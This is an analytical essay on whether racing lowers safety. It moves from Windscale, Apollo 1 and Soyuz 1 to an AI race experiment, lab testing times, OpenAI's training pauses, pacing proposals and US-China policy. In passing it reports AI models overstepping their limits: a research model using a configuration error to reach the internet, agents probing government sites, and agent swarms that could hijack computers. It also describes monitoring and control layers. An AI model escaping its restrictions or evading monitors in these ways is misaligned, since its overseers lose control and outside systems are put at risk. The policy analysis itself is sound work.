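Graphite in a reactor stores energy as neutrons knock its atoms out of place, and it can release that energy suddenly as heat. The operators therefore warmed the reactor from time to time to release the energy in a controlled way. On 8 October 1957, during one of these releases, they thought the graphite was cooling too early and heated it a second time. Some of the fuel caught fire. They discovered this on the 10th and put the fire out with water on the 11th. A later estimate attributes about 240 cancers to the radioactivity that escaped.

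The official inquiry board, led by William Penney, concluded that the second heating had come too soon and too fast, that the temperature gauges were in the wrong places for this operation, and that the staff had no proper manual for it. The board thought a burst uranium can had probably started the fire, though it could not rule out a lithium cartridge. It did not blame the demand for tritium, and Penney was badly placed to do so because he ran the laboratory that was waiting for it. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's atomic programme, later put much more weight on military demands that had overstretched both the reactors and their staff.

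The hurry certainly reduced the safety margins, but ignorance may have mattered as much. British engineers knew little about energy stored in graphite, and a slower programme would still have had to release that energy while relying on the same badly placed gauges. Britain was also hurrying to meet a diplomatic deadline, with no rival about to overtake it. Despite the rush, the chimneys were fitted with filters because the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on them after construction had begun, and they trapped much of the radioactive dust.

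### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The United States had a real rival in the space race of the 1960s, and President Kennedy had publicly promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo spacecraft on its launch pad when a fire broke out. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, the pressure inside held it shut, and all three men died.

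NASA's review board never established what started the fire, though it suspected the wiring. It criticised the amount of flammable material in the cabin, poor workmanship, and the failure to treat the rehearsal as dangerous. It also found that the spacecraft had left the factory with 113 significant engineering changes still to make. This is a clear sign of haste, but the board did not blame the deadline for the fire. It thought the Apollo team had been so absorbed in the hard problems of space travel that it neglected ordinary questions of crew safety. But Gene Kranz, a flight director, later said he had told his staff that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day.

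NASA was also overconfident because it had used pure oxygen on all its earlier crewed flights without a fire. A Soviet trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, had burned to death in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, but the Soviets kept this secret until 1986. NASA already knew of similar fires in American test chambers, so learning of his death might not have persuaded it to stop using pure oxygen, but rivals who hide their accidents do deprive each other of safety information.

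The evidence of haste is stronger in the Soviet case. By early 1967 the Soviets had not flown a crew for two years, while the Americans had flown ten. Party leaders wanted a success in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. All three attempts to launch the new Soyuz spacecraft without a crew had gone seriously wrong. The Soviets launched Vladimir Komarov in it anyway on 23 April. One solar panel failed to open, controllers cut the mission short, and the main parachute did not come out of its container. Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground. The Soviet commission blamed the parachute system, but a technical inquiry of this kind does not explain the decision to fly a man after three failed tests.

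Deadlines can also do harm when there is no rival. Investigators found that before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, NASA had been under pressure to keep to a schedule for building the International Space Station, although its former rival Russia was by then a partner. Schedule pressure is therefore weak evidence that a race was to blame.

Even in a race as intense as the one to the Moon, both countries accepted long delays after the fatal accidents of 1967. NASA stopped flying people for more than 20 months and the Soviets for 18. NASA replaced the hatch, changed the cabin air used on the launch pad, and still landed on the Moon in July 1969.

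### An experiment with 338 players

History can't be rerun without the rival, but researchers can put people in an artificial race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company competing with one other company. In every round both players chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The choices also earned money in an experimental currency:

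| A player's earnings per round | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or tied player who had played Unsafe could lose everything in a setback. This risk rose with the share of rounds they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

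The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, to predict how often they played Unsafe, but it did not. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The payoffs help explain why the threat of a setback had so little effect. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The player who makes it has an expected payoff of about 99 units, compared with 59 units each when both players always play Safe. Theory predicts the most corner-cutting in very decisive races like this one.

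The researchers then looked for other patterns, and patterns found this way are less reliable than a successful prediction would have been. The strongest pattern was that players copied their opponents. In a level game, a player who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two full statistical models, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result was barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.048). In the other model, which left out what players did in the first round, the effect was somewhat smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates in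 both models instead linked being ahead to slightly more Unsafe play.

Winners also played Unsafe more often on average than losers. This follows from the rules, because only Unsafe moves can put a player ahead. It also means that players who are behind must have faced an opponent who played Unsafe more often than they did. When they play Unsafe themselves, they may therefore be retaliating rather than acting out of fear of losing. An experiment that randomly gave some players a head start could distinguish between these explanations.

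Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks with a rival than without one. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. In AI, one company's accident could harm all the others, which might make them more cautious or just more frightened of each other. The copying result applies best to AI, since it suggests that one company's visible recklessness could spread.

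### Testing time and safety reports

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but only days with the new o3 model. One tester called this reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the *Financial Times*'s sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and still took safety seriously. Automation could account for some of the time saved, but people involved in the testing attributed the cut to competition, which is unusually direct evidence.

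Two models are too few to show a trend, however, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a wide range of tests and works with outside testers. Anthropic limited its Mythos-class models to approved partners for about two months before putting one on general sale. Governments have also begun to influence when models are released. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages so that officials could evaluate it first, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

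Rivalry between countries may be shortening government tests. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that the period had been 90 days, and links the order to Trump's wish not to slow American companies while Chinese open models advance. In September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). That reduced outside testing, but neither company did it to beat the other, and Britain is not really America's rival in AI.

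Some companies have released models without the reports that normally describe their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report some weeks later. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its report in August. None of the companies blamed competition, and Google described its first release as experimental. Hurry could plausibly explain the late reports, since a company that has already done the tests needs only time to write them up, but it explains less well why a report was never published. California has required large developers to publish such reports since January 2026, so a missing report is now weaker evidence of how much care a company takes voluntarily.

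Companies behind the frontier did worst in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed, and Anthropic came first. This fits the idea that followers cut safety to catch up. But smaller companies also have less money for safety staff, and Anthropic's founders cared about safety before their company reached the frontier. A ranking from one summer isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

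### Staff, compute and money

Companies rarely publish how many people work on safety, so a Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to count them from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (March 2026) reports that Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic objected that its safety work is spread across all its teams. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, so moving more than 100 people to safety projects late in the year would nearly double that number.

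Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports the newest figures for compute, which also come from Anthropic. In one week of July 2026, the company used about 6% of its research compute for safety. Within the research that AI carried out itself, safety's share of compute was 12%. Anthropic classed work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true safety share may be higher. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also said that some safety research needs people more than chips. OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to one safety team in 2023 and dissolved the team within a year.

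A low share does not prove that competition keeps it low, because a monopoly might spend even less. But Anthropic has come close to making the connection itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company expects its measurements to change if developers agree to slow down together, though it doesn't specify which ones or by how much. It was more direct about speed in its prospectus. According to the reading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not automate its own research, and that most of its plan for pacing depended on the rest of the industry. On 22 September, ten days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, the company launched Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI had recently released GPT-6 Astra, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out, but the order of the two launches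 doesn't show why either happened.

Competition also brings in money that companies can spend on safety. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If research kept the same share of that compute, the amount spent on safety would have fallen only if safety's share had been above 24% a year earlier. Anthropic has not published the earlier share, but one that high is unlikely, so safety work has very probably grown in absolute terms. Whether it has grown fast enough depends on how much harder the models have become to control,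 which can't be determined from a company's accounts.

### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence against a simple race to the bottom is that OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice within three months. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 and the warning signs about Astra, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring of what models do, which adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

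Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI held back while its closest rival carried on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no company can hold back while its rivals continue. Sam Altman later said that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because it needed to concentrate on safety and alignment (ynet's *סם אלטמן* (2026)).

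In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

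Both pauses followed an embarrassing failure, so they resemble the halt after Apollo 1 more than a precautionary pause, though they were much shorter. A post on the Alignment Forum, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, complains that the company did not publish in advance the standard it would have to meet before restarting. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that market pressures will partly determine how long such efforts last. But he also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Companies also compete for researchers, and that competition can favour the more careful employer.

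Some of the failures at OpenAI came from ignorance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that in July the company suspended employees' access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. A company without rivals could have made the same mistake. It might have spent longer looking for problems first, but it might also have discovered this one only by using the model.

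### What customers will pay for

Amodei argues that business customers reward safety because they want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). Anthropic's sales are consistent with this claim but don't prove it, since customers may instead be buying Claude because it writes software well.

Economists have long expected markets to make products safer, provided that buyers can judge the danger and are the ones harmed by it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, explain why AI meets these conditions poorly. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and many possible victims are not customers, so their losses don't reduce sales unless courts or regulators intervene. The researchers also doubted that being first is always an advantage,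 since followers can benefit from the leader's progress. When it isn't an advantage, competitors have less reason to hurry.

Customers therefore probably push companies towards reliability, such as a model that does not delete a client's files. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a model from helping a stranger attack a hospital. Governments can supply some of that pressure. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreigners from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way round its safeguards against hacking. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, it had to suspend the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic called the weakness narrow, but losing almost three weeks of sales gives any company a reason to test more thoroughly next time.

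### Records that would settle it

Researchers would need the same facts about every major model: when training finished, how long each group of testers had, what they found, what the company changed, and when it released the model. They could then check whether a company tests for less time when its nearest rival is close. Unexpected releases by competitors would be especially useful. If OpenAI launches a model earlier than anyone predicted, and Google then shortens tests it had already scheduled, the change can't be due to anything Google learned from testing its own model.

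An agreement to slow down would provide another test, but only if companies publish their figures beforehand. Anthropic's 6% is a start, but it covers only one company and one week. Other developers would have to count safety work in the same way for the figures to be comparable. If the share rose at several companies soon after an agreement and fell again when the agreement broke down, competition would be the most likely cause. Researchers would also need to count failures, because a company can spend more on safety without becoming safer. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitors blocked more than 20,000 of its research agents' decisions, or about one in 47,000, but nobody outside the company knows how many would have done any harm.

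## Comparing a full-speed lead with a slower one

Nobody yet knows how much racing reduces safety, but governments still have to decide how fast to develop AI. The United States could go at full speed, slow down alone while trying to stay ahead of China, or slow down under an agreement that China also keeps. In the autumn of 2026, American politicians often argued as if the only alternative to full speed were a complete halt. Dario Amodei, whose essay had started the argument, had not asked for a moratorium, but Qi reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said there could not be one without losing the competitive edge to China.

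### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons in September for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared this would outrun people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

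He proposed pacing, under which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an organisation such as METR the same kind of access as its own employees. The evaluators would test finished models, examine how the company trained them, report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff similarly. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and has since started working with such evaluators.

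Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce, so Amodei says some of this coordination would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while recognizing that compliance is hard to verify. Amodei does not insist on this order, but the later steps depend heavily on the evaluators, because companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down when they can't see what it is doing.

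He also set the condition that democracies keep a lead over China that is "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He wanted the United States to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. A bigger lead would give American companies more time to work on safety.

But the same measures make an agreement with China harder. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told NDTV that China would want the United States to remove its export controls and blacklists in return for cooperation on AI. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths or the data-centre components that American companies buy from it. Scott Bessent would answer that China negotiates only because it is behind. Both could be right if the American lead makes China willing to negotiate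 and removing the chip controls then becomes its main demand.

### How governments and rivals reacted

Amodei's competitors were more receptive than his government. The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a slowdown, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. According to Kumari, Altman warned that people could lose control of AI, or that one person or company could gain too much power through it. However, a company can easily endorse a joint slowdown, because doing so commits nobody to anything until the others move.

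President Trump refused, writing that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, also called the risks overblown.

Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state media called them fear-mongering meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Li Yong, a Chinese trade researcher, told Qi that talk of slowing down gave American companies a face-saving excuse for not gaining an overwhelming advantage from their huge investments. Each government claimed that the same proposal would help the other country, which suggests that neither had worked out how it would affect the gap between them.

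### The hotline and the White House Accord

Both governments soon softened their tone. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting in November. They also agreed to improve crisis communications between their militaries, the Associated Press reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

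Such a channel could matter a great deal if an American company's agents escaped and attacked computers in China, which Chinese officials might otherwise mistake for a deliberate attack. But in mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also does not slow development.

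Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, a much broader commitment than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement. On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

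At home, the administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump called "morally binding". ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI of every kind.) Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
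- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The Accord resembles Amodei's first step, but the outside auditor might not have the same access as an employee. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, and they promised only to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord has no legal force and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

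David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The text mentions that its measures might eventually become law, so both men could claim to have got what they wanted.

### Proposals for a law

In November Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators, which would make much of the Accord compulsory. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit to itself. He points out that Democrats will control both houses of Congress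 from January. They could pass such a law, but Trump could veto it. Of the three main bills already before Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a more cautious approach. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded in IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government should prepare for this without committing itself yet. The first step would be to define the point at which automated research becomes seriously dangerous. If companies crossed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. The United States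 would meanwhile try to extend its lead over China.

Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They worry that governments would regulate badly, and that a public backlash could produce crude measures such as broad bans on data centres. Their approach keeps open the option of slowing down while giving up little. But somebody still has to recognise the danger point in time, and the companies closest to it will have the strongest reasons to argue that they have not reached it.

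### Objections to pacing

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) says he thinks pacing would make the United States lose the race. He writes that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model that everybody else builds on. He says that China is already ahead in open models, and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. He argues that Amodei's plan would stop American companies from competing, because it assumes that every model has an owner who can withdraw it, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

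He is right that the two conflict. But American open-weight models are well behind the frontier, so Congress could pace the most capable models and leave the open-weight ones alone. That would address his point about open models but not his fear that China would reach superintelligence first.

Sacks suspects the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture, which means using rules to protect themselves from competition. Audits and evaluators do cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, and an agreement among today's leaders to slow down would look a lot like a cartel. But limiting the speed of frontier development restricts the leaders most and gives newcomers time to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down gives up its lead. The Straits Times reports that Sacks also thinks the companies want to avoid lawsuits over AI that does serious damage.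 He may well be right about their motives, but if they fear such lawsuits, they presumably think AI could do that damage.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks pacing is too weak. She wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Building such a system more slowly only postpones the disaster if control is impossible, but the extra time could be decisive if control is just difficult. A pause would also have to include China, or it could last only as long as the American lead.

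Some safety rules would hardly slow anyone down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists several that are fairly cheap. Companies would have to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, not retaliate against whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass deaths. These rules are a good answer to the claim that any regulation will make America lose the race to China. But they don't settle the argument about pacing, because pacing is meant to slow companies down.

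### What an American slowdown would do to China

ChinaTalk concluded in December 2026 that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because so much Chinese progress depends on American progress. Most people assume instead that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and eventually overtake the American ones. ChinaTalk's analysis covers both limits on what companies may use to build AI, such as compute or automated research, and delays in releasing finished models.

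Limits on compute would shorten the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that loses half its chips loses less than half its lead over a rival with very few. In the simple model that converted compute into months, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by 3.25 months, or by about 3.9 months if the true lead is nine months.

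| Share of American compute given up | Lead left, if it is now 6.5 months | Lead left, if it is now 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| Half | 3.3 months | 5.1 months |
| Three quarters | None | 1.3 months |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they are based on China gaining as much from copying as before. A follower gains less from copying as it catches up, and nothing once nobody is ahead of it.

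A one-off cut in compute shortens the lead by a fixed number of months, but a limit on the speed of progress shortens it further every month the limit lasts. If American companies go at half speed and China continues at full speed, China closes a gap of 6.5 months in 13 months. But if half of China's monthly progress comes from following American work, China slows to three quarters of its old speed, and closing the gap takes 26 months. The half share is invented for illustration, but the example shows that how long a lead lasts during a slowdown depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from following American work.

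Delays in release have a different effect. ChinaTalk supposes that Chinese companies gain about six months by drafting, or learning from American models. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about that much longer to learn from it, so the real gap might not change much and could even widen. American companies would lose income, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

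But delayed release is not pacing, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. An unreleased model can still misbehave inside the company or help build its successor. Delays would also make China look closer than it is. If Chinese models are seven months behind by public release dates and American companies wait an extra six months to release theirs, the gap would appear to be one month, at least until the lack of new American models to copy slowed Chinese developers down. Politicians could then claim that the gap was alarmingly small, and the American companies could refute them only by revealing what they had kept secret.

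The argument also weakens if China stops depending on American models. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. If such barriers work, China will lose less help when American companies slow down, though the United States will also have a larger lead to use up. ChinaTalk doubts that the barriers will work. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign computers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Companies can't easily hide what a model does when it writes software, because it often works on the customer's own machine.

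ChinaTalk also doubts that China could keep up through better engineering alone. It worries more that Beijing might make superintelligence a higher priority if it saw a real chance of taking the lead.

### A break-even calculation

Even if a slowdown puts the American lead at some risk, it may still be the safer choice. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if the United States goes at full speed, *b* the chance if it slows down but stays ahead, and *c* the chance if China takes the lead. If slowing down costs America its lead with probability *q*, the danger of slowing down is

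(1 − *q*)*b* + *qc*.

This is less than *a* when

*q* < (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*c* − *b*).

The numerator is the danger that a successful slowdown removes, and the denominator is the danger that a failed slowdown adds compared with a successful one. The formula applies when *c* is greater than *b*, and slowing down makes sense only if *b* is less than *a*. Any danger that China will catch up even if America races, for example by stealing a model, is part of *a*.

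Nobody knows the real values, so these are only illustrations:

| Assumption | *a* | *b* | *c* | Slowing is safer if the chance of losing the lead is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Full speed is less dangerous | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10% |
| Extra time helps little | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 17% |
| A Chinese lead is far worse | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 12.5% |
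| A Chinese lead is no worse than an American race | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 100% |

Suppose a slowdown has a 25% chance of costing America its lead. In the starting example, slowing down reduces the danger from 20% to 15%. If the danger at full speed is only 12%, the same slowdown raises it to 15%. Two people can therefore agree about the chance of losing the lead and the danger if China takes it, but disagree about slowing down because one thinks a slower American lead is ten points safer than a full-speed one and the other thinks it is two points safer.

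The AI Futures Project assumes a much higher danger. In the slower ending of its *AI 2027* scenario, the company that slows down keeps its lead only because the government gives it the compute of its American competitors. Gan took his 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from another of the group's scenarios, and in his model a common rule with at most a year's delay lowers that chance to 47%. With those values for *a* and *b*, slowing down is safer as long as the chance of losing the lead is below 53%, even if a Chinese lead made catastrophe certain.

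### Which disagreements change which number

Trump and Huang disagree with Amodei mainly about *a*, the danger of leading at full speed. If that danger is 1% and slowing down halves it, a country that puts the danger of a Chinese lead at 30% should slow down only if its chance of losing the lead by doing so is less than 2%. Trump's policy follows from his belief that the danger is a hoax, not from his remark that whoever wins AI wins, which is about how bad losing would be.

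The value of *b* depends on what researchers can do with the extra time. Amodei thinks today's models can teach them a great deal. If the important problems appear only in more capable models, the extra time will lower *b* less. Delaying only the release of models lowers *b* less than slowing their development would, because the dangers inside the company remain. Ansari's objection is, in effect, that pacing leaves *b* too high.

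People disagree about *c* partly because they fear different things. Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and companies, and strengthen its army. A Chinese lead could make all of this worse even if no model escaped control. Bauschard replies that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, since nobody has explained how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI will also put *c* closer to *a*, because an American system can escape control too. But each person has to use the same definition of catastrophe for all three numbers. Someone who counts Chinese domination as a catastrophe in *c* should also count the abuse of AI by an American government in *a* and *b*.

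Leavy and ChinaTalk disagree about *q*. ChinaTalk says America is unlikely to lose its lead but gives no probability. *q* depends largely on whether the United States could notice China catching up and speed up again in time. Herbert York thought the United States could safely wait to build a hydrogen bomb because it would detect a Soviet test. A Chinese company could keep a new model secret, but it would struggle to hide the huge number of chips it would need to pull far ahead. A slowdown that the United States can quickly reverse is therefore much less risky than one that breaks up research teams or leaves data centres unbuilt.

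### Slowing by agreement

An agreement with China would lower the danger further, because both countries would take more care and have less to fear from each other's progress. Suppose it reduced the danger to 6% if both sides kept it. If China cheated, it might have an even chance of taking the lead, which would put the danger at 20%, halfway between 10% and 30%. If going full speed also carries a 20% danger, signing is better as long as there is any chance that China will comply. If full speed carries only a 12% danger, signing is better only if China is at least 57% likely to comply.

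Inspection changes this result more than trust does. If the United States could detect cheating early enough to cut China's chance of taking the lead to 10%, the danger under a broken agreement would be 12%. Even if the danger at full speed were also only 12%, signing would leave the United States no worse off if China cheated and better off if it complied. This is a good reason to follow IFP's advice that the two governments use their new dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The incident channel will not provide verification, because it depends on each side choosing to report its own accidents. The auditors in the White House Accord report to the boards of American companies, so Beijing has no reason to rely on them.
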